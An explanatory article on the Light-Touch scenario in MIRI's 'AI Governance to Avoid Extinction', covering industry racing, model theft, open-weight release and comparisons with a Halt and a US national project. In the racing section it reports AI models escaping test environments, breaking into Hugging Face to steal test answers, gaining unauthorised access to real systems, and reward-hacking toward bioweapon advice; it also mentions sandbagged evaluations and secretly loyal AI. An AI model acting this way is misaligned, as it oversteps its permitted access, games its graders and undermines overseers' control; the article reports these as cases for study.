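# The Light-Touch scenario in MIRI's "AI Governance to Avoid Extinction"

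## The paper and what it means by Light-Touch

Light-Touch is a scenario in which private companies direct the development of artificial intelligence (AI) and the government intervenes little. Barnett and Scher (2025) describe it in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* as one of four ways the world might respond to AI systems that substantially outperform human experts in every intellectual field. They expect such systems in the 2020s or 2030s, and they think the present course of development is highly likely to end in catastrophe, up to and including human extinction.

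Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000. MIRI began with technical research on alignment, which means giving AI systems the goals and constraints their developers intend. In 2023 it started to shift towards policy and public communication. Barnett and Scher belong to its Technical Governance Team, which studies problems such as how one country could check that another is keeping an agreement about AI. According to his MIRI staff biography, *Aaron Scher*, Scher joined the team in July 2024 and specialises in international coordination and verification.

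Their paper is a research agenda. Most of it is a catalogue of about 400 questions, which Barnett and Scher sorted mainly by scenario and addressed to the US national security officials and AI governance researchers who might answer them. They labelled some questions as ones that only people inside the government or an AI company are well placed to work on. When the pages on Light-Touch mention a policy option, the authors are usually asking whether it would work.

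They also note that the document reflects the views of their team "rather than MIRI overall", though the two positions are close. MIRI holds that the only reasonable response to the danger is to stop AI development altogether until someone solves the alignment problem. Barnett and Scher also want a halt, but they see too little political will for one at present, so they mainly ask that humanity preserve the option to halt.

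### Four risks and four scenarios

Barnett and Scher judge each scenario by how well it avoids four outcomes. Loss of control means that AI systems disempower humanity in pursuit of goals that are not ours, which they think would probably end in extinction. They regard this as the default result of building superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses humanity in all strategically relevant activities) in the near future. Misuse means that malicious or careless people cause catastrophic harm with AI, for instance by making biological weapons. War means a catastrophic conflict between great powers over AI. Lock-in means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, such as a stable, global authoritarian regime.

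When the team announced the agenda in a post of the same title on the web forum LessWrong, a reader objected that it grouped disasters from which humanity could recover with disasters from which it could not. The reply agreed, and suggested that people who care most about the long-term future should probably treat loss of control as the worst of the four risks, followed perhaps by lock-in, and then by misuse and war. That is close to the team's own order of priorities, since MIRI describes extinction-level risk as the team's focus and the other large risks as secondary concerns. The weighting affects how people judge Light-Touch. Someone who cares only about extinction will judge the scenario almost entirely on loss of control, while a defence official may worry just as much about a terrorist with an engineered virus.

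Barnett and Scher favour the Off Switch and Halt scenario. Governments would first build an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional capacity to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. They could then use it to impose a Halt, a coordinated and enforced global moratorium on dangerous AI development. The Halt would last until work could resume safely, which might take decades.

In the US National Project, the US government leads a race to superintelligence and seeks control over AI worldwide, perhaps through a centralised effort like the Manhattan Project. The government would aim for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other actor could effectively challenge its holder. Barnett and Scher, who do not endorse this scenario, drew it from the writings of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

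Threat of Sabotage is a scenario in which states keep AI weak by sabotaging, or threatening to sabotage, each other's projects. This does not strictly require a treaty. A government holds back because it expects a rival to corrupt its training runs or, at the extreme, destroy its data centres.

Light-Touch is the scenario closest to existing practice. Companies keep building more powerful AI systems, and governments mostly let them. Barnett and Scher call all four scenarios illustrative and expect reality to be some mixture of them.

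### What the government does in Light-Touch

In Barnett and Scher's account, Light-Touch differs from the US National Project in that the companies' chief executives or boards, rather than government officials, are in charge of AI development. The government may still be fairly active. It may require certain security measures or help the companies put them in place. Barnett and Scher think that without such measures, foreign states would probably steal the weights (trained parameters) of the leading models, and American companies would lose much of their advantage. The government may also regulate the companies to reduce dangerous racing between them, and it may become a large customer, especially for military and cyber uses.

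Barnett and Scher compare the result to the defence industry, where contractors mostly run themselves, do a lot of business with the government and must meet specific security requirements. The comparison fits the legal relationship fairly well but is weaker on control, because a maker of fighter aircraft largely builds what the military orders, while an AI company in this scenario decides what to build next and can sell it to almost anyone.

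"AI Governance to Avoid Extinction" uses the name Light-Touch a little loosely. It says that the AI landscape of May 2025 largely fits the scenario, but "without security interventions or interventions to reduce dangerous racing". The name therefore covers a bare version, which is the world as the authors saw it when they wrote, and a fuller version in which the government has added those measures and otherwise left the companies alone. Some objections apply much more to one version than to the other. Model theft is a serious objection to the bare version, but it has less force if security is good enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Loss of control is an objection to both, since a developer with excellent security may still not know how to give a superintelligence the right goals, although less racing would leave more time to find out.

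### The interventions listed for study

Several of Barnett and Scher's questions about Light-Touch concern what a government could do short of taking over. Some of these are about how much of private AI development the government and the public should each be able to see, and whether a company would tell the government if it found evidence that its own systems were dangerous.

Honest testing is a large part of this. Governments can learn what a model can do by having it evaluated, but a company can make a dangerous model look harmless, which is known as sandbagging. It could put little effort into drawing out the model's abilities, give outside testers a weaker version, skip the relevant tests, or fail to report the results. It could also submit a version it has trained to refuse dangerous requests, so that testers see refusals and learn little about the underlying ability. One possible remedy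 Barnett and Scher mention is audit trails to show that the model in use is the one the testers examined. For tests that involve classified information, they suggest running the model on government hardware in secure facilities.

The authors single out the question of competition as especially important: how could a government with a light touch coordinate the domestic AI projects so that they race less? They offer a long and rather mixed list of options:

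- mandatory safety standards, for example a duty on every developer to have a responsible scaling policy, which is a written commitment to take certain precautions as its models become more capable
- government inspections, audits and independent compliance monitors
- a clearing house for serving AI models, on the pattern of those in financial markets
- central allocation of computing power, that is, of the specialised chips that AI development needs
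- a limit on the number of firms that may operate
- sharing of benefits and windfall profits between companies, so that coming second is less of a disaster

Companies might also do some of this themselves by signalling to each other that they are behaving well or sharing safety research, though Barnett and Scher ask whether antitrust law would hinder this.

Some of these measures are heavy regulation. A government that decides how many firms may build advanced AI, and how many chips each one gets, has taken over much of what the firms' boards would have decided. Barnett and Scher do not say where Light-Touch ends. It is also unclear where the US National Project begins, because they apply their questions about it to softer forms of government involvement as well. This makes light regulation harder to defend or attack, because the label covers both a government that asks for a transparency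 report and one that rations computing power.

The remaining proposals stay closer to existing institutions. Under liability law, a developer would have to pay for harm that its systems cause, and the authors note a suggestion that existing liability rules will be a key part of AI governance. They ask what can be learned from earlier partnerships between the state and private makers of security technology, and how to steer rules that were already being developed in 2025, such as the European Union's codes of practice. They also ask whether companies could keep the benefits of wide access while limiting the danger, for instance by serving a model only through their own interface and monitoring for misuse.

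Barnett and Scher also study light measures to learn which ones would put the world in a better position to move to an Off Switch later. They name export controls and transparency reporting requirements as candidates. A government that already knows who is training large models, and where, would have less to build if it later decided to stop them.

### Why a likely scenario gets little space

Light-Touch takes up about seven pages of the paper, compared with about sixteen for Off Switch and Halt and about fifteen for the US National Project. Barnett and Scher think Light-Touch is likely in the short term and describe it as the world that many people implicitly assume will continue, but they give it less space because it does not seem stable enough, or seem to reduce risk enough, to deserve more. The appendix explains that they direct their attention according to both how likely a scenario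 is and how far they think work within it could reduce catastrophic risk. Light-Touch does badly on the second criterion, so they treat it mostly as a starting point and look for ways to make it somewhat safer or to leave it.

The team has kept to this order of priorities. Most of the reports MIRI lists from after May 2025 are about how to restrict AI development or verify that others are restricting it. One, from November 2025, contains a draft international agreement to halt the advance towards superintelligence.

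MIRI was still using the description almost a year later, on 13 April 2026. Its *Summary* (2026), an informal restatement of the paper, calls Light-Touch "similar to the current state of affairs (as of April 2026)", with governments leaving most development and key decisions to the companies. MIRI offers no survey of laws to support this, so it is an informed characterisation rather than a finding. The *Summary* lists visibility into the companies, stronger security against theft by states and efforts to stop dangerous competition as things governments may do as AI becomes more important. By MIRI's account, then, the world in April 2026 was still close to the scenario without these measures.

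### The assumptions behind the judgement

An appendix to the paper lists the assumptions that Barnett and Scher expect readers to dispute. They say their predictions and plans would change if these assumptions were substantially wrong. Three of the assumptions matter most for Light-Touch.

Barnett and Scher assume that alignment is a hard technical problem. They say researchers understand very little about how the most advanced AI systems work or what goals these systems develop in training, and that a solution may take decades of dedicated effort. They also expect AI to go from roughly human level to superhuman in less than a decade, and possibly much faster. If both assumptions are right, companies that set their own pace will reach superintelligence long before they know how to make it safe. Barnett and Scher do not argue at length that alignment is hard, but refer readers to earlier work,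 including a 2024 paper by Barnett and Jeremy Gillen. Readers who found that work unconvincing will find little here to change their minds, and will have less reason to accept the most serious objection to Light-Touch.

Another assumption is that defensive technology will often fail against weapons that AI has helped to create, especially biological weapons. Barnett and Scher apply this to defence against terrorists and between nations. It matters especially for Light-Touch because powerful AI would probably spread to many people in that scenario, and living safely with that would depend on good defences. The argument holds even if defences can block most kinds of attack, because a society that can't stop an engineered pandemic is still open to catastrophe.

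Finally, they assume that the United States will come to take the military and economic consequences of AI seriously, and that China will recognise and respond to what the United States is doing. This assumption supports their prediction that Light-Touch cannot last, but has much less to do with their view that it is dangerous. If governments remain inattentive, private companies will stay in charge for longer, which would make matters worse on the paper's other assumptions.

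## How racing, theft and open release make the scenario dangerous

Barnett and Scher call the present arrangement uniquely dangerous because AI companies race each other and foreign governments may steal their models or research secrets. Each problem makes the other worse. Companies in a hurry have less time for caution and alignment research. They also reach advanced AI before their security can keep out a state, so a rival state takes the models and becomes another close competitor to the American companies. Open release is a further danger, since anyone can use a published model.

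Racing leads mainly to loss of control, because the developers of the strongest systems most need to get alignment right. Open release leads mainly to misuse. Theft contributes to both, and any kind of proliferation does so to some extent. A model that is useless for making weapons may still help its new owner do AI research, and every extra group at the frontier would also have to agree to stop.

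### Racing and loss of control

Barnett and Scher expect unforeseen difficulties as AI passes human level. Noticing and then solving these problems takes time, so they think a developer in a race will solve only the easiest ones.

Anthropic has provided the clearest evidence that competition weakens safety commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's remark that unilateral commitments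 made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. The promise does not cover the case Barnett and Scher worry about, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change besides competition. It said that its tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company would find some of the higher requirements very hard to meet alone. It also wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". The change is therefore good evidence of how a cautious company expects a race to affect it, but weaker evidence that the race had already forced it to do anything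 dangerous.

On 28 July 2026 employees of several leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and one policy expert told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many of them wanted only the option of a pause.

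Reporters often describe this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the others do, so promises to slow down fail unless somebody enforces them. This model is right if winning is worth having, but Barnett and Scher assume it is not, because a misaligned superintelligence would cause extinction whoever built it. A company that believed this would gladly slow down if it was confident that its rivals were doing the same, so it would mainly need a way to check. Anthropic's conditional promises and the signatories' request for tools fit this more hopeful model better. But the prisoner's dilemma applies again if even one serious developer thinks the race can be won.

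A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had left a test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The earliest was in April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, which judged the damage limited in both companies' cases. Anthropic's models did not need to break out, as some news reports said they had, because somebody had mistakenly left internet access open in an outside organisation's test environment.

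Neither company blamed competition, but some details fit Barnett and Scher's account of the effects of haste. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission, and about a month later, on 27 June, staff investigating a security alert decided the test could continue.

Anthropic provided more telling evidence in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which said that by the spring the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. A training environment is a set of tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards, and a badly built one can reward cheating. To test the effect, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems, and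 it gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations.

This is one way that haste could contribute to loss of control. A company with too little time to check its training tasks may produce a model that has learned to cheat, and that model may do harm to get a better score. However, Anthropic thinks that cheating in training is only one cause of such behaviour. A break-in during a test is also far less serious than the disempowerment of humanity.

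Both companies also showed they could slow down. In April, before any of this was public, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. OpenAI paused some work after the Hugging Face breach and delayed the release of its Astra model. Competition evidently leaves room for pauses of weeks or months. Barnett and Scher think alignment may need decades, and nothing in 2026 suggests a company would wait that long on its own.

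Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in early September. In a post quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and, according to an interview in Axios' *Scoop*, had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead to cut corners later. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one, which arguably supports Barnett and Scher more than the resignation does.

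A few days later, the industry's leaders seemed to shift toward slowing down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace on 12 September, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed. Their agreement created a legal problem that Barnett and Scher had raised as a question. An antitrust suit filed that month accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

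There is little sign of slowing so far. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Amodei has since published a second essay, which combines voluntary steps by Anthropic with proposals for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement (reviewed in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2 December 2026).

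### Theft and copying

Anthropic's statements about its defences give some support to the prediction that AI companies will be unable to keep states out of their systems. The highest of the security levels for model weights defined by the research organisation RAND, SL5, is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hackers. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

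Anthropic recommends roughly the level below, SL4, for every developer whose models could dramatically accelerate AI research or help moderately resourced teams with expert backing make new kinds of biological weapon. It says it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The security standard it adopted in May 2025 does not try to stop sophisticated insiders or employees whom a state has compromised. Anthropic said its models were not yet dangerous enough to require this. By April 2026 it had decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences and that its Mythos model was capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers. It then cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

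Even so, there is no publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights. That is only mildly reassuring, because a company may not notice a theft or may choose not to disclose it. Anthropic found its models' intrusions only when it looked for them, about three months after the earliest one. OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of its own cloud infrastructure, and a foreign intelligence service might well be able to do the same.

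There is more public evidence of copying through a model's outputs, though much of it consists of accusations. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one and so acquires some of its abilities without access to its weights. By the summer of 2026, American accusations that Chinese companies do this were common enough that two senators introduced a bill against it, and Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Better protection of the weights does not prevent distillation, because the copier uses the model much as a customer would. The chain of events Barnett and Scher describe can therefore happen without theft of the weights, although a distilled copy usually gives a rival less than the stolen original would.

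Amodei's September essay shows how theft or copying speeds up the race. He argued that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals, chiefly projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, before those rivals pull ahead. A successful theft could erase that lead at once, leaving the companies no time for caution. Leaders who reason as Amodei does would probably respond by hurrying. One could argue that the risk of theft instead slows the race, because a company that expects to lose its model has less to gain from being first.

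### Open release and misuse

Stealing a model takes skill and probably a lot of money, but anyone can download an open-weight model. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Users can then remove its safeguards. The developer of a closed model can still correct a weakness after discovering it.

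Barnett and Scher expect the default course to include the open release of highly capable models. By late 2026 this was happening, though the best open-weight models came from China and were some months behind the strongest American models, most of which were closed. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model may therefore be public within a year, unless the developers who are behind withhold it. When the US government delays the release of an American model, this does not affect a Chinese model that is already on thousands of computers.

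Open-weight models also have strong commercial support. In July 2026 more than 50 companies signed a letter arguing that these models give businesses wider access to AI, promote competition and are essential to American leadership. The signatories did not want every model to be open, and wrote of reserving frontier-scale capability for frontier problems. Anthropic did not sign, but said it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

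The summer's break-ins give some idea of the danger from cyberattacks. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that got into other organisations' systems were running without their usual safeguards, which is how a criminal could run an open-weight model of the same ability. The Center for AI Safety acknowledges the companies' point that open models can help defenders too, but thinks attackers generally have the advantage. The break-ins were accidents during testing, so they are good evidence of what such models can do but little evidence of how often people would misuse them.

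The evidence is much less clear for biological weapons. The nonprofit SecureBio reviewed the risk that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, would substantially enable a catastrophe with chemical or biological weapons. It judged the risk very low but not negligible for known kinds of weapon, and low, with substantial uncertainty, for new kinds. Anthropic said in February that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies might settle the question, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

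### Defensive acceleration

The main answer to proliferation is to make society harder to harm. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out this idea in the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* and called it d/acc, for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. Buterin wanted people to speed up technologies that favour defence, and divided these into protection against physical attack, disease, cyberattack and misinformation. For example, cleaner indoor air and early detection would slow both engineered and natural viruses.

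The argument is partly political. Buterin wrote that free and decentralised societies can flourish where defence is easy, because people don't need a powerful protector. If attack is easy, they have to choose between constant danger and a central authority strong enough to suppress it. He took extinction from AI seriously but also feared what a single group in charge of AI might do. In July 2025 he applied the argument to *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast in which a superintelligent AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons. He objected that the forecast had the leading AI advance enormously while everyone else's defences stayed almost unchanged. He argued that a world able to cure most diseases would also be much better at stopping a plague.

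In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to change the world over decades, much as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. On misuse, they argue that a model often lacks the information to determine what a request is for, such as whether a persuasive email is meant for marketing or fraud. They would therefore put most defences outside the model, such as in email filters. They also think that non-proliferation is brittle, since it has to keep working as the cost of building a capable model falls, and that it concentrates AI in a few companies whose failure would then affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to absorb shocks, including ones nobody has predicted.

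This side can point to the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026), Hugging Face did this using a Chinese model running on its own machines. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that the answer was broad access to AI "for every defender, everywhere". But the defence worked only after the attackers had got in, and a company can replace a stolen password much more easily than a city can recover from an epidemic.

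Barnett and Scher's objection starts from this kind of difference. They accept that defensive technology could avert some risks, but the strategy succeeds only if defenses work in every domain where AI could help someone cause a catastrophe, and they doubt that defenses can work against biological weapons. Defenders also cannot rely on deterrence. Nuclear powers hold back because they fear retaliation, but that threat does not deter a terrorist who intends to die, so society would have to block each weapon.

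This is demanding. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are five such domains and that the defence in each independently has a 90% chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To raise it to 95%, each defence would need to be about 99% reliable.

The result depends heavily on the failures being independent. If they tended to occur together, perhaps because the same negligent governments were responsible for all five domains, the chance of avoiding all of them could be as high as 90%. The calculation also treats each defence as either holding or failing completely. Air filters that only slow an epidemic could still save millions of lives by leaving time for a vaccine. An attacker also usually has to get past several obstacles. With three independent obstacles that each stop 80% of attempts (again an invented figure), fewer than 1% would succeed.

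Barnett and Scher recognise some of this. They suggest that monitoring DNA synthesis, the making of genetic material to order, could reduce some biological risks at small cost. They also think that strong controls on the supply chains of dangerous technologies would make defensive acceleration more viable, though these would probably require much more government involvement. This seems right, and it narrows the disagreement. The best version of the defensive strategy leaves AI development fairly free but regulates laboratories and suppliers quite strictly. Whether it still counts as a light touch depends on whether the term refers only to the regulation of AI.

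Defence is a better answer to misuse than to loss of control. Defenders in a world of superintelligent AI would depend on AI systems of their own, and if alignment is as hard as Barnett and Scher think, they could not trust those systems either. Narayanan and Kapoor largely avoid this difficulty because they doubt that such superintelligence is coming. Buterin does face it, and has never relied on defence alone. In his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*, he proposed liability rules for AI and, in case those proved too weak, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. This would be far shorter than the Halt Barnett and Scher have in mind, but it would need much of the same infrastructure as their Off Switch.

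## How Light-Touch compares with the other three scenarios

Barnett and Scher rate each scenario low, mid or high on the four risks and list its main advantages and drawbacks.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid | Careful AI development; international legitimacy; slow disruption of society | Difficult to implement; not a complete strategy; benefits of AI arrive slowly |
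| US National Project | High | Low | High | High | Central ability to impose safeguards; limited proliferation | Arms race; breaks international norms |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid | Fast economic benefits; provokes other countries less; easy, because it is the default | Companies race; proliferation; few controls available; untenable |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid | Slower AI development; needs little cooperation | Unclear stability; escalation |

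The ratings are judgements that Barnett and Scher based mainly on their general descriptions of the scenarios, not calculations from probabilities or a scoring rule.

By these ratings, the Halt is at least as safe as every other scenario on every risk, so it ranks first however a reader weighs the risks. Light-Touch equals the Halt on lock-in and is worse on the other three risks.

The choice between Light-Touch and the US National Project is closer. They are equal on loss of control. Light-Touch is two steps worse on misuse, but one step better on both war and lock-in. If every step counts the same and the risks add up, a reader who gives misuse, war and lock-in the weights m, w and l should find Light-Touch safer when w + l is greater than 2m. With equal weights, the two scenarios tie. By the same arithmetic, Light-Touch is safer than Threat of Sabotage only for someone who gives war more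 weight than loss of control plus twice the weight of misuse, which is an unusual position.

The LessWrong exchange is relevant to these weights because the reader who objected to grouping the disasters together expected policymakers to face real trade-offs between the risks. The person who replied suggested prioritizing loss of control first and lock-in second. Light-Touch ranks above the National Project in that order, because the two tie on loss of control and Light-Touch does better on lock-in. An official whose job is to prevent terrorism would probably prefer the National Project.

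This is a fairly weak result for Light-Touch. MIRI describes its advantages on war and lock-in as possible and slight, so a full step on the scale may overstate them. Two scenarios rated "high" for loss of control can also differ in how likely it is. If it were even slightly more or less likely under the National Project than under Light-Touch, someone who puts extinction first would care more about that difference than about the whole lock-in column. It is unclear which scenario has the higher risk, because a single American project could slow down without fearing an American competitor but might also provoke a faster Chinese project.

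### Whether a Halt is feasible

The ratings describe how dangerous each scenario would be if it happened. They leave out how likely governments are to bring it about, and the main objection to the Halt is that they are unlikely to do so. Barnett and Scher list this difficulty as a drawback, but it doesn't affect the Halt's four ratings, which are all low or mid.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple and that authoritarian countries would continue if democratic ones stopped. He later called for a slower pace, in September 2026, but that is still far less than a Halt.

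Barnett and Scher assume that a Halt is feasible. Their team defended that assumption more fully six months later in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. They concede that neither country was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign it, but argue that leaders who understood the danger would act, because even a 10% chance of extinction is far more risk than governments accept in, for example, the nuclear industry. They add that political will is often missing "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a near miss or a surge of public support could change things quickly. They propose starting with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, followed by direct lines between officials and advance notice of large training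 runs, with verified limits later. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks a Halt is impossible, but it gives little reason to expect one soon.

There is also the technical objection that countries would cheat. The draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and monitor runs above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues think this could work because AI chips are specialised, few companies make them, and a large training run needs thousands of them.

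But algorithms also improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, so nobody would monitor the run. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research, which Scher and colleagues admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. The problem may be more urgent than they assumed. A December 2025 post that MIRI lists suggests that catch-up progress might be as fast as 60-fold a year, in which case the same fall would take a little over a year.

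A government choosing between Light-Touch and a Halt also has to consider what happens if it tries for a Halt and fails. A failed attempt would probably still be worthwhile if it left the world in Light-Touch with better monitoring of chips, but it could be worse than no attempt if it drove development into secret state facilities. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a hidden project against abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

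### China and the quieter race

Barnett and Scher expect Light-Touch to alarm China less than a National Project would. American companies would appear to carry on business as usual, and the US government would not openly signal that it meant to disempower China. China would then have less reason to race or to sabotage American projects. A government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would look much more like weapons development.

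Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar see a similar danger in centralisation. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they suggest that China might respond by centralising its own development, trying harder to steal model weights, or even blockading Taiwan. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.) They add that pooling computing power could give the United States a longer lead, which could let it slow down at the most dangerous stage. Their best guess is that centralisation would make the race with China worse overall.

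Events in the autumn of 2026 suggest that a race between private companies also involves tension between governments. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia's chips in overseas data centres without importing them. A month earlier, China had proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

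A government can therefore leave its AI companies under their boards' control and still fight openly over what their foreign competitors may buy. Barnett and Scher list export controls among the light-touch actions worth studying, so measures that might make Light-Touch safer can also make it more provocative.

However, licensing rules are much milder than sabotage or war. The Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public and does not cover access to models through websites or programming interfaces. China's commerce ministry also gave preventing misuse as one of its aims. Nobody can observe how China would have reacted to a National Project over the same months, so the two measures do not refute Barnett and Scher's comparison. They are consistent with MIRI's more modest version of it, in which the risk of war is only slightly lower. MIRI also warns that war remains a danger if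 the American lead is clear or if other countries suspect one. Private ownership may do little to reassure Chinese officials who expect an American company to build a decisive weapon.

### Several projects or one

The lock-in argument mostly concerns how many groups control advanced AI. Davidson and Hadshar argue that merging the West's projects would concentrate power in ways that are hard to undo. The merged project would have more resources than any of its predecessors, and no competing developer would have the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct. The merged project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI. It would be closer to the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

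These effects could make a coup easier. A small group inside the project might train its AI systems to be secretly loyal to the group, and few outsiders could find out. The government could try to prevent this by writing checks and balances into the project, or by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. Davidson and Hadshar think such rules would be less reliable than real competition, because a powerful project could later abandon them. They conclude that centralisation is probably harmful on balance, but stress that they are very uncertain.

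Barnett and Scher reply that Light-Touch could still produce massive economic inequality and would not rule out a seizure of power. Even with several AI developers in the world, someone could use extortion to try to take over, for example. They call the net effect on the distribution of power unclear, which is a little surprising because they rate Light-Touch a step better than the National Project on lock-in. One explanation is that the National Project aims to control other countries, so it could lead to worse lock-in even if power inside the United States were equally concentrated in both scenarios.

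The Halt's rating on lock-in is also puzzling. Barnett and Scher rate it mid, the same as Light-Touch, because somebody might abuse central control of computing power. Yet Scher and colleagues later wrote that the default course carries far greater risk of authoritarianism than their treaty. On the default course, they expect a private company, perhaps with government partners, to build superintelligence and leave between one and ten people in control of it. If they are right, Light-Touch is worse than the Halt on every risk, including lock-in.

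This danger depends on those few people being able to control what they have built. If alignment is as hard as Barnett and Scher believe, the company's leaders would probably lose power along with everyone else. The argument for having several projects should therefore matter most to people more optimistic about alignment than MIRI.

### Sabotage as a check on the companies

Threat of Sabotage could grow out of Light-Touch without anyone planning it. Barnett and Scher base the Threat of Sabotage scenario on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 by analogy with nuclear deterrence. As Hendrycks and Khoja restate the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a superpower would not remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, so it would threaten to sabotage any project that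 seemed to endanger its survival. According to Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, the targets could include data centres and the energy infrastructure that training needs.

For this to work, a dangerous project must pass through some level of AI progress that other countries can detect while they still have time to stop it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies this as a key assumption. The threat also has to be credible, and each side needs to know what would provoke an attack. Barnett and Scher are unsure whether these conditions will hold.

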